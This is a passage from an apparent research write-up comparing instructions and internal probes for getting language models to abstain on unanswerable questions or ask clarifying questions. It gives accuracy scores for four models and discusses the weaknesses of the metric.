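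Kamiński and colleagues tested whether an instruction closes the gap between what a model's internals register and how it replies to single questions. They scored a reply as correct if the model refused an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one. Without an instruction, four models scored 0.32 to 0.43. Adding one line that told them to abstain when necessary raised this to 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for a system that made the model abstain whenever a probe fired. But half of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.50, and much of the improvement could come from the models refusing more often rather than getting better at choosing which questions to refuse.

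The threshold hurt the probe system's performance. For two of the models, the system flagged 94 to 99 per cent of the maths problems, including the complete ones, and none of the SQuAD questions. Within each dataset, the probe still usually ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones, so its signal was fairly informative even though the resulting decisions were poor.

In the conversations, the system asked for a clarification when the probe fired. A simulated user replied with one of the conditions that it had not yet revealed. The table shows how often the model's final answer was right:

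| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Told to ask when unsure | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Asks when the probe fires | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Asks whenever information is missing | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Restates the user's messages before the final answer | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

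The fourth row uses the true labels, so it shows what a perfect detector would achieve. It beat the probe by 0.08 at most, and for Qwen it did worse than ordinary replies. Better detection would therefore have helped little in these conversations.

The probe did make the models more cautious, cutting the rate of premature answers from 0.92–0.99 to 0.23–0.69. But a premature answer did little harm, because the user then supplied the remaining conditions and the model revised its answer. Many real users who forget to give the van's capacity would instead take the first number they get.
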